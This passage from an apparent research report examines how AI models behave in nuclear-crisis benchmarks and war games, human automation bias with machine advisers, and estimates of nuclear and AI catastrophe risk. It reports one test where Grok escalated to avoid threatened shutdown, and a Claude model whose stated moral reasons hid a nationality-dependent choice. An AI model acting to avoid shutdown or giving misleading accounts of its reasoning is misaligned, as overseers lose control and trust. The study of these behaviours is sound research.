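Models look much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios for it, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

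In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear weapons, with the options listed in random order. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

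Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because the first figure is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. A player who chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, would choose it at least once in about 47 percent of games with 31 choices. The rest of the gap must have other causes. The benchmark's models had no opponent who remembered their last move, no territory to lose and no deadline.

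Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on just 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although the runs differed only in the order of the options. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Kahneman and his colleagues called such inconsistency in human judges "noise". A government that consulted such a model once would not know whether the answer was typical.

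However, a consistent model can still choose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with all five runs agreeing on 72 percent of escalation prompts. It chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 percent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the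 other five models.

Making models choose from a fixed list may hide what they would do if they could answer freely. When Jensen and colleagues offered "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed across all topics had a nuclear element, so the fixed list probably did not hide a general preference for nuclear weapons.

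### What the models have read

One explanation for escalation is the text models are trained on. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about accepting defeat, or stopping a nuclear war after the first few weapons have been used. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Records of the private meetings where officials doubt those threats are mostly unavailable to the companies that train models.

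Reddie and Panda see games between models as evidence about models, not about how people would fight. Reddie helped run the SIGNAL games, which had human players. Both think strategists should write more about ways out of a war, partly because future models will learn from that writing.

Their explanation fits the benchmark fairly well, since a model trained on decades of writing about deterrence might be expected to threaten often and strike rarely. It is less useful for explaining why GPT-5.2 behaved differently in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without, because the model's training data was the same in both. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which companies reward answers that human raters prefer, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that strong enough pressure can overcome this reluctance. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records.

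### What players are told to achieve

Another explanation is that the games ask for escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in three versions:

- Both sides set their own aims. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.
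- Red also received new battlefield nuclear weapons. The two sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

Giving players a new goal led to nuclear use, while giving them new weapons did not. League and Dawson acknowledge that this pattern could be a coincidence, because they played each version only a few times. Their players also described moves in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying both the goal and the way players enter their moves. This would be inexpensive and would show whether earlier results came from the models or from the rules of the games.

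RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a separate set of AI-run simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Human players also respond to a game's rules, as the two RAND versions of the "Cold War Game" showed.

Goals don't fully explain escalation, because models given the same goals behave differently. In Payne's scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities and ended in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. A demanding goal seems to raise the chance of escalation by an amount that depends on the model.

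Repeating a game many times does not remove this uncertainty. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. A thousand runs can measure precisely how one model behaves in one game, but the result will include any flaws in the model or the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier, so a model may sometimes be repeating history from its training text.

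### The language of reasoning

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models become more restrained when they reason in Japanese. In the test, the model advises a nuclear-armed country facing an enemy without nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model chooses only the last move, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The instructions say that the country's leaders expect to win and that the enemy cannot retaliate, but do not mention civilians. Launching always guarantees victory, though in one scenario the country is so far ahead that it would win without launching.

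The table shows how often models launched in that scenario, with 30 runs in each language.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

When the country was losing badly, the effect of language on Claude Sonnet nearly disappeared, with launch rates of 97 percent in English and 90 percent in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. Changing the language does not always lower the launch rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every run in French and Portuguese.

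Touchent then varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately. With an English question, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese question and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, so the reasoning language mattered more. But the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, another sign that adding one sentence to the prompt can greatly change the results.

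In Japanese, the models often brought up moral costs that the instructions had left out. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese has more words tied to the suffering caused by the atomic bombs. That would be a version of the training-text explanation, since the models would draw on different writing in each language. It is a guess, because none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Moral language was associated with restraint. In English, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. The moral reasoning may have caused the restraint, or the model may have produced both together.

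### Newer models

Most of these results come from models older than the leading ones in use in December 2026. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon. Of the three models compared with human experts, two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from 2023. Later models could be more restrained, or better at getting what the game rewards.

*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a post on the writer's own website, describes a more recent, informal test from November 2026. It covered Claude Sonnet 5.5 and versions of GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi. In response to a minor naval incident, all five always chose a diplomatic protest over mobilization. Fitoussi then told them that if they made another peaceful choice, they would be permanently shut down and replaced by human diplomats. Four models still almost always chose the protest, but Grok escalated in 299 of 300 runs. Grok's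 escalation is an example of the second step in the argument for loss of control, in which a system avoids shutdown to pursue its goals, though Fitoussi practically invited it with this prompt.

In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, the model must decide whether to destroy a missile battery that is about to kill 1,000 of the country's civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. It gave moral reasons for both choices and never mentioned nationality. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This is a reason for caution about Payne's 780,000 words of reasoning, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what changed its decision.

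### Setting models beside people

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers that choose nuclear use | Under 2% |
| Payne, no deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or above | 17% |
| Payne, with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or above | 100% |
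| Touchent, all scenarios and languages | Final moves that launch | 93 to 100% |

A model's rate of nuclear use depends on what winning requires, whether the enemy can retaliate, how many chances the player has to strike and what counts as a strike, so none of these figures is its "real" rate. Human results vary for the same reasons. Because the people and the models faced different problems, comparing their rates is meaningless. Models look more dangerous than people if Payne's 95 percent is set beside the eight out of 15 Taiwan games in which human teams used nuclear weapons, but less dangerous if the benchmark's 2 percent is set beside the half of survey respondents who preferred a nuclear strike when 40,000 American lives were at stake.

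A fair comparison would give people and models the same briefing, goals, options and number of turns, and count the results the same way. It would also have to compare teams of people with teams of models, since a group of officials may restrain a member who would have fired if acting alone. Lamparth and colleagues came close to this, but their war game did not include nuclear weapons and the models they tested are now old.

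The easiest next step would be to put the benchmark's questions to human experts, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. This would need many experts, because they disagree sharply with one another, and each should be asked more than once. Without repeated answers, researchers couldn't tell whether a model whose five runs agree 43 percent of the time is less consistent than a human adviser.

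## Whether people catch the errors of machine advisers

Most military AI only advises, which is safe as long as the people it advises notice when the advice is wrong. In the spring of 2026, American officials discovered a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship only after military aircraft had taken off.

### The Chinese ship

CNN reported the episode on 18 September 2026, citing four people familiar with it. During the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Schuler, the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

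Armed personnel prepared to board. According to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report "only just before the planned operation". They found that AI had helped generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but this seems to be a misreading of CNN.

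Other parts of the story are less certain. All the sources are anonymous, and only two of them described the preparations to board. One said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Americans might have boarded the ship, found nothing and apologized. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the analysis look reliable, but nobody has reported what its readers thought. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear why officials looked again. A routine check would mean that the safeguards worked, though very late, whereas the military was lucky if someone just happened to be suspicious.

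The analyst passed on the chatbot's mistaken claim about the cargo without adequate checking, and the military sent up aircraft before establishing where the claim came from. Using AI to write the report may have done as much damage as using it to identify the cargo, because readers are more likely to question a chatbot's answer than a formal intelligence report.

Intelligence services made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but a search in Saudi Arabia found none. So the 2026 case does not prove that AI has made such errors more common. AI could well do so, because an analyst with a chatbot can produce more reports, and readers cannot tell which statements a person has verified. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard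 for verifying information from AI.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as the analyst did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the American military overlooked a note saying that one target was a school, which may have been an error of omission.

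People also reject good advice, often because earlier false alarms have made them distrust the machine. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air defense system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

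The Navy trained its Aegis crews to make their own judgments and to expect equipment to fail. The Army taught crews of its very similar Patriot missile system to react quickly and trust the machine, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Telling people to trust machines less would therefore replace some accidents with others. People need to know when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach.

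### A test in nine countries

Most experiments on automation bias have been small and American. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden.

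In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what the technology can do. If so, an armed force that gives chatbots to millions of staff with brief training may be creating many of the most trusting users, though the differences between the groups are modest.

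Participants also deferred to human advisers. They changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI when Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The 23 percent figure understates how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the suggestions were right about half the time, so a suggestion would have matched a participant's first answer in about half the rounds. If people changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements.

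Deferring was sometimes reasonable, because participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, and the adviser sounded competent. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 percent of the time after advice from an AI, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got every practice round wrong. The participants had nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that fairly junior military staff do this kind of identification and would not judge very differently from the public. Patriot crews had far more training than these participants, but their training taught them to trust the system.

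### The Patriot shootdowns

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot system for much of his career. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that its automatic mode, which fires unless an operator intervenes, came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army became confident in it. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on it, without success.

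In March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired in self-defense and killed both men on board. Commanders then left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired.

The second shootdown, of the American F-18, happened under this new rule. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", which caused one of them to fire. The extra check failed because it depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, how the machine would respond to the order.

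An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training relied on rote drills, and the Army had staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers after 1991. The job is also badly suited to people. Major General Michael Vane, then head of Army air defense, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

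Hawley had predicted this kind of accident and might be inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the way the Army operated Patriot, along with the system's displays and software. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at a misidentified target. The crew was fully "in the loop" and still did not catch the error.

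The Army later taught trainees to question the system's identifications. As of 2017, according to Hawley, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Doctors with AI advisers

The best recent experiments with language models come from medicine, where researchers can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. They scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to the model evidently did not use much of its good advice, perhaps because they distrusted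 it or did not know how to question it.

Later trials were more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a second trial by Goh and colleagues made better decisions about patient care with GPT-4 but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial, so there is little sign that human review made a good model's answers more accurate.

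Human review matters most when the model is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received biased answers from a language model often kept their first diagnosis or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to more than 5,800. Keeping a diagnosis after bad advice can also be the right response, and the physicians tended to rate the biased answers neutral or poor, so some of them probably recognized that the answers were flawed.

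A study of 27 radiologists gives clearer numbers, though it did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts that Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
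|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters had built trust and then supplied many wrong suggestions, so the figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes with real products.

Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which covers 560 AI-aided estimates of how many cells in a sample were tumor cells. The AI's advice moved their answers across an important threshold only 67 times, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. The new errors are about 7 percent of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so this figure is not comparable with the mammogram results. Time pressure did not make pathologists accept bad advice more often, but it seemed to make the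 resulting errors larger, which is worrying for anyone who has to judge a missile warning in a few minutes.

### What a second check adds

Suppose a machine's advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a person who checks it carefully misses 5 percent of those errors. If the person always checks independently, the share of cases in which an error gets through is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A person who sometimes simply accepts the advice lets through many more:

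share that gets through = m × (d + (1 − d) × h)

The share of cases in which a machine's error goes uncaught is m × (d + (1 − d) × h), where m is the machine's error rate, d is how often the person defers without checking, and h is the share of the machine's errors that the person misses when checking. If m and h are both 5 percent and d is 60 percent, the result is 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05), or 3.1 percent.

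| How often the person defers | Cases in which an error gets through |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.25% |
| 10% | 0.73% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| Always | 5% |

A person who defers to the machine 60 percent of the time catches only 38 percent of its errors, compared with 95 percent if they always check. The mammogram study suggests that deference this high is possible. Assuming the radiologists would have done as well with no suggestion as they did with a correct one, their results with wrong suggestions imply deference of about 75 percent for the least experienced group and 45 percent for the most experienced. Both figures are probably too high, because correct suggestions must have helped the radiologists.

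Improving the machine can make the combined error rate of machine and human worse. Suppose the machine errs in 5 percent of cases and human checking reduces that to 3.1 percent. If the machine's error rate then falls to 4 percent and people stop checking, 4 percent of cases go wrong. Hawley observed this kind of complacency after the Patriot missile system's early success.

Adding reviewers helps only if they do not all defer for the same reason. A second reviewer who deferred 60 percent of the time, independently of the first, would reduce the 3.1 percent to 1.9 percent. But if both reviewers trust a report because it looks official, the second may catch nothing the first missed. Everyone who received the report about the Chinese ship saw the same polished text, and officials found the error only when they examined what the report was based on.

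People farther from a decision are sometimes better placed to catch a mistake than those closer to it. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea in 2024, hitting one, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the officer noticed friendly markings on what others had treated as an incoming cruise missile.

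Having people decide before they see the machine's advice can make their check more independent. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces overreliance, but participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment also answered first and still often deferred to the advice. Explanations from the machine help when they make its answer easy to verify, but otherwise they can increase trust in bad advice. An intelligence report could list which claims came from a chatbot and link each one to its source so that readers can verify it.

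Independent checking also takes time and trained staff. During the war with Iran, American forces struck about 340 targets a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 170 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A large military could pay for that many people, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led early Pentagon AI projects, said that in 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

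A careful reviewer will also reject some good advice. If the machine is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of its correct recommendations, the reviewer blocks good advice in 4.75 percent of all cases. The fully independent reviewer catches errors in the same share of cases, so review is worth having only when acting on bad advice is worse than ignoring good advice. That is usually true of a recommendation to launch nuclear weapons, though a government afraid of losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might disagree.

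### AI that can only object

A government could also reverse the roles, so that people give the orders and an AI can only question or delay them. A faulty AI could not then launch an attack or recommend one. Its worst errors would be delaying a justified order or failing to object to an unjustified one. The trial by Everett and colleagues offers some indirect support for this arrangement, since physicians did better with AI as a second opinion than with their usual resources. On the Vincennes, an AI that made the crew confirm whether the aircraft was climbing might have saved the airliner.

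But people can ignore a machine's warnings. When unreliable speed readings shut off the autopilot on an Air France jet in 2009, the crew stalled the plane and did not recognize the stall even though a stall alarm was sounding. If an AI flagged 80 percent of mistaken orders and leaders reconsidered half of those, it would stop only 40 percent of the mistakes. A compulsory delay would not depend on the leader listening to the AI, and it would give human advisers time to object.

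People may also become less careful if they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar concern that Airbus aircraft may weaken pilots' skills by protecting them from some of their own errors. A leader could make an error of omission by taking the AI's silence as approval. The AI might also be too deferential to object. *Trusting the Tool* describes how language models that look for security flaws in software also defer to another program's findings.

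The main drawback of a brake is that it weakens deterrence, which requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will come. The Patriot system shows how a brake can disable a weapon. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. There was often too little time to get approval before a ballistic missile arrived, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

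An American president may have less than ten minutes to respond to a warning of nuclear attack, so a ten-minute delay would rule out launching before the warheads land. An enemy who knew about the delay could plan an attack around it, or corrupt the AI so that it objected to every order. The United States could still retaliate from submarines. A country whose weapons might not survive an attack would lose much more from the delay and would probably refuse it. Horowitz expects these same insecure governments to use AI in the most dangerous ways, which means they need the delay most.

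Limiting the delay to first use would reduce its disadvantages. A president who orders a nuclear strike during a conventional war usually has hours to spare, and an AI could use them to test the intelligence behind the order. Governments that rely on the threat of early nuclear use, such as Pakistan's, would still object. The policy would also need a rule for deciding when an enemy attack had begun and the delay no longer applied. If a warning from sensors were enough, a false alarm like the one Petrov faced could end the delay just when it was needed. Waiting for a confirmed nuclear explosion would avoid that, but only a government prepared to be hit first could accept it.

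A second official with the power to delay an order could provide much the same protection without any AI. An AI would add to that protection if it noticed evidence that officials had missed, or raised objections they were afraid to make. Arthur Schlesinger kept mostly quiet in the meetings before the Bay of Pigs invasion. An AI would have no career to protect, though its developers would have to make sure they had not trained it to please the person giving the orders.

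## Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is

Close calls, war games and experiments with advisers show how people and machines make mistakes, but not how often a mistake would kill millions of people. Researchers estimate the chance of nuclear war by counting the years without one, modeling how one could start, or asking people who study the subject. For estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, only asking people is of much use, and their answers can differ by a factor of more than 100.

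### Counting quiet years

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but that does not make the annual chance zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to handle such cases, known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened in k of n years, and every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens next year is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

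With no nuclear weapons used in war for 81 years, the estimated chance of use in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. The same method gives about 11 percent for the next ten years combined. A rough upper limit is 3.6 percent a year, because at higher rates 81 years without use would be very unlikely.

These figures depend on choices that the record cannot settle. Starting the count in 1945, so that it includes Hiroshima and Nagasaki, doubles the estimate to 2.4 percent. A common variant of the rule, which gives more weight beforehand to rates near zero or one, halves the original estimate to 0.6 percent. The method also treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, like any other year. It counts the use of even one small weapon on a battlefield as an event, so the chance of a nuclear war that kills millions must be lower.

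### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate such risks. Their examples are natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could have lived to observe. They think past frequencies deserve no confidence at all in the extreme case of an event certain to end humanity.

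The intuition is that people can only find themselves in a world that has survived, so its survival doesn't show how likely catastrophe was. In the same way, someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes will catch only large fish, however many small ones are in the pond.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose the annual chance of a war that kills everyone is either 1 percent or 5 percent, and both seemed equally likely in 1945. Humanity had a 44 percent chance of lasting 81 years at the lower rate and a 1.6 percent chance at the higher one. Our survival therefore favors the lower rate by about 28 to 1. Thomas accepts that, among worlds that survive, the true rate of dangerous events tends to be higher than the observed one. But survival also makes a low rate more likely, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

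Thomas's position is the stronger one. The disagreement also matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave plenty of people to record them. The past 81 years without a nuclear war are therefore ordinary evidence about how likely one is, though 81 years is too short a period to provide much evidence.

### A fault tree for false alarms

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the chance of a rare disaster from the chances of smaller failures. The disaster goes at the top of a diagram, with its possible causes below. Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add the probabilities, which is approximately right, when any one failure is enough.

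Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a fault tree for a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack by the other. An alarm has to pass through the American system of warning conferences, and the president then has to order a launch. They assume that Russia's system works in much the same way. The main inputs are:

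- a yearly chance of a serious crisis between the two countries of 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 percent
- a crisis length of 13 to 30 days
- 43 to 255 routine alarm conferences a year, from American records for 1977 to 1983
- either no threat assessment conferences a year or two, from the same records
- the chance that a leader who believes the warning might be real will launch

A computer drew 10,000 combinations of inputs from these ranges. The median annual chance of war was 0.9 percent and the mean was 2 percent, with 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

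The last input is the weakest. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false warning that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and Yeltsin did not launch. They use the same reasoning as the rule of succession, which turns one case without a launch into a one-in-three chance of a launch next time. That seems much too high for a leader in peacetime. Oddly, assuming fewer false alarms also raises the estimated danger of each one, because it leaves fewer examples of officers rejecting them.

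The model also leaves out deliberate attacks, unauthorized launches and every other pair of countries, so its estimate is too low as a measure of all nuclear risk. Its alarm data are more than 40 years old, because NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s. The model is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, the median risk falls by about two-thirds if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders longer to check a warning.

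### What nuclear experts expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists. In it, 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. A sample of the American public put the probability at 10 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent.

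The experts' figure is about 2.4 percent a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the period. Compared with the 11 percent from the rule of succession, it implies that roughly one nuclear use in five would kill more than 10 million people, which is believable. The fault tree fits the forecasts less well. The experts gave a 1.3 percent chance that any country would detonate a nuclear weapon by 2030 in the mistaken belief that it was under attack, and the superforecasters gave 0.1 percent. The fault tree's median rate gives about 5 percent over the same period for the United States and Russia alone.

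Williams and colleagues also asked how much certain policies would reduce the danger. Under one, the five oldest nuclear powers would jointly assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for ending the American president's sole authority to launch. The superforecasters said 7 and 3 percent. Both groups therefore expected the AI policy to help more, though the comparison is not quite fair because that policy would bind five countries and the other only one. Some respondents also thought that ending sole authority would raise the risk by slowing the response to an attack.

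Such panels have little track record on nuclear questions. In a 2005 survey organized by Senator Richard Lugar, specialists' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20 percent, and none occurred. The forecast may still have been sound, since an event with a 20 percent chance usually doesn't happen. Disagreement among forecasters is a clearer reason for caution. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

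### Why AI has no base rate

The rule of succession gives very different estimates for AI depending on when the count starts. Counting from 1956, when researchers named the field, gives 70 years without an AI-caused catastrophe and an estimate of 1.4 percent a year. Counting only the three years or so in which capable agents have existed gives 20 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because the rule assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, while AI systems can do things in 2026 that they could not do in 2023 and will have changed again by 2030.

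Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to illustrate why a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have a star. Lohn argues that for AI, this kind of missing information matters much more than the chance in the roll itself. A forecaster who says 25 percent may have good evidence that catastrophe is unlikely, or hardly any evidence either way. Lohn suggests asking forecasters separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it.

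### What AI researchers and forecasters say

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked one group how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. The second event is narrower, so it cannot be more likely than the first. Describing how the disaster might happen seems to have made it more believable.

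The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered both dangers and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while superforecasters put it at 2.1 percent. The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

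A smaller project brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others skeptical of the risk, to find out why they disagreed. After long discussions, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the skeptical group at 0.12 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

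*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's newest risk survey, from May and June 2026. The panelists considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10 percent of humanity by 2030, and a 2 percent chance by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

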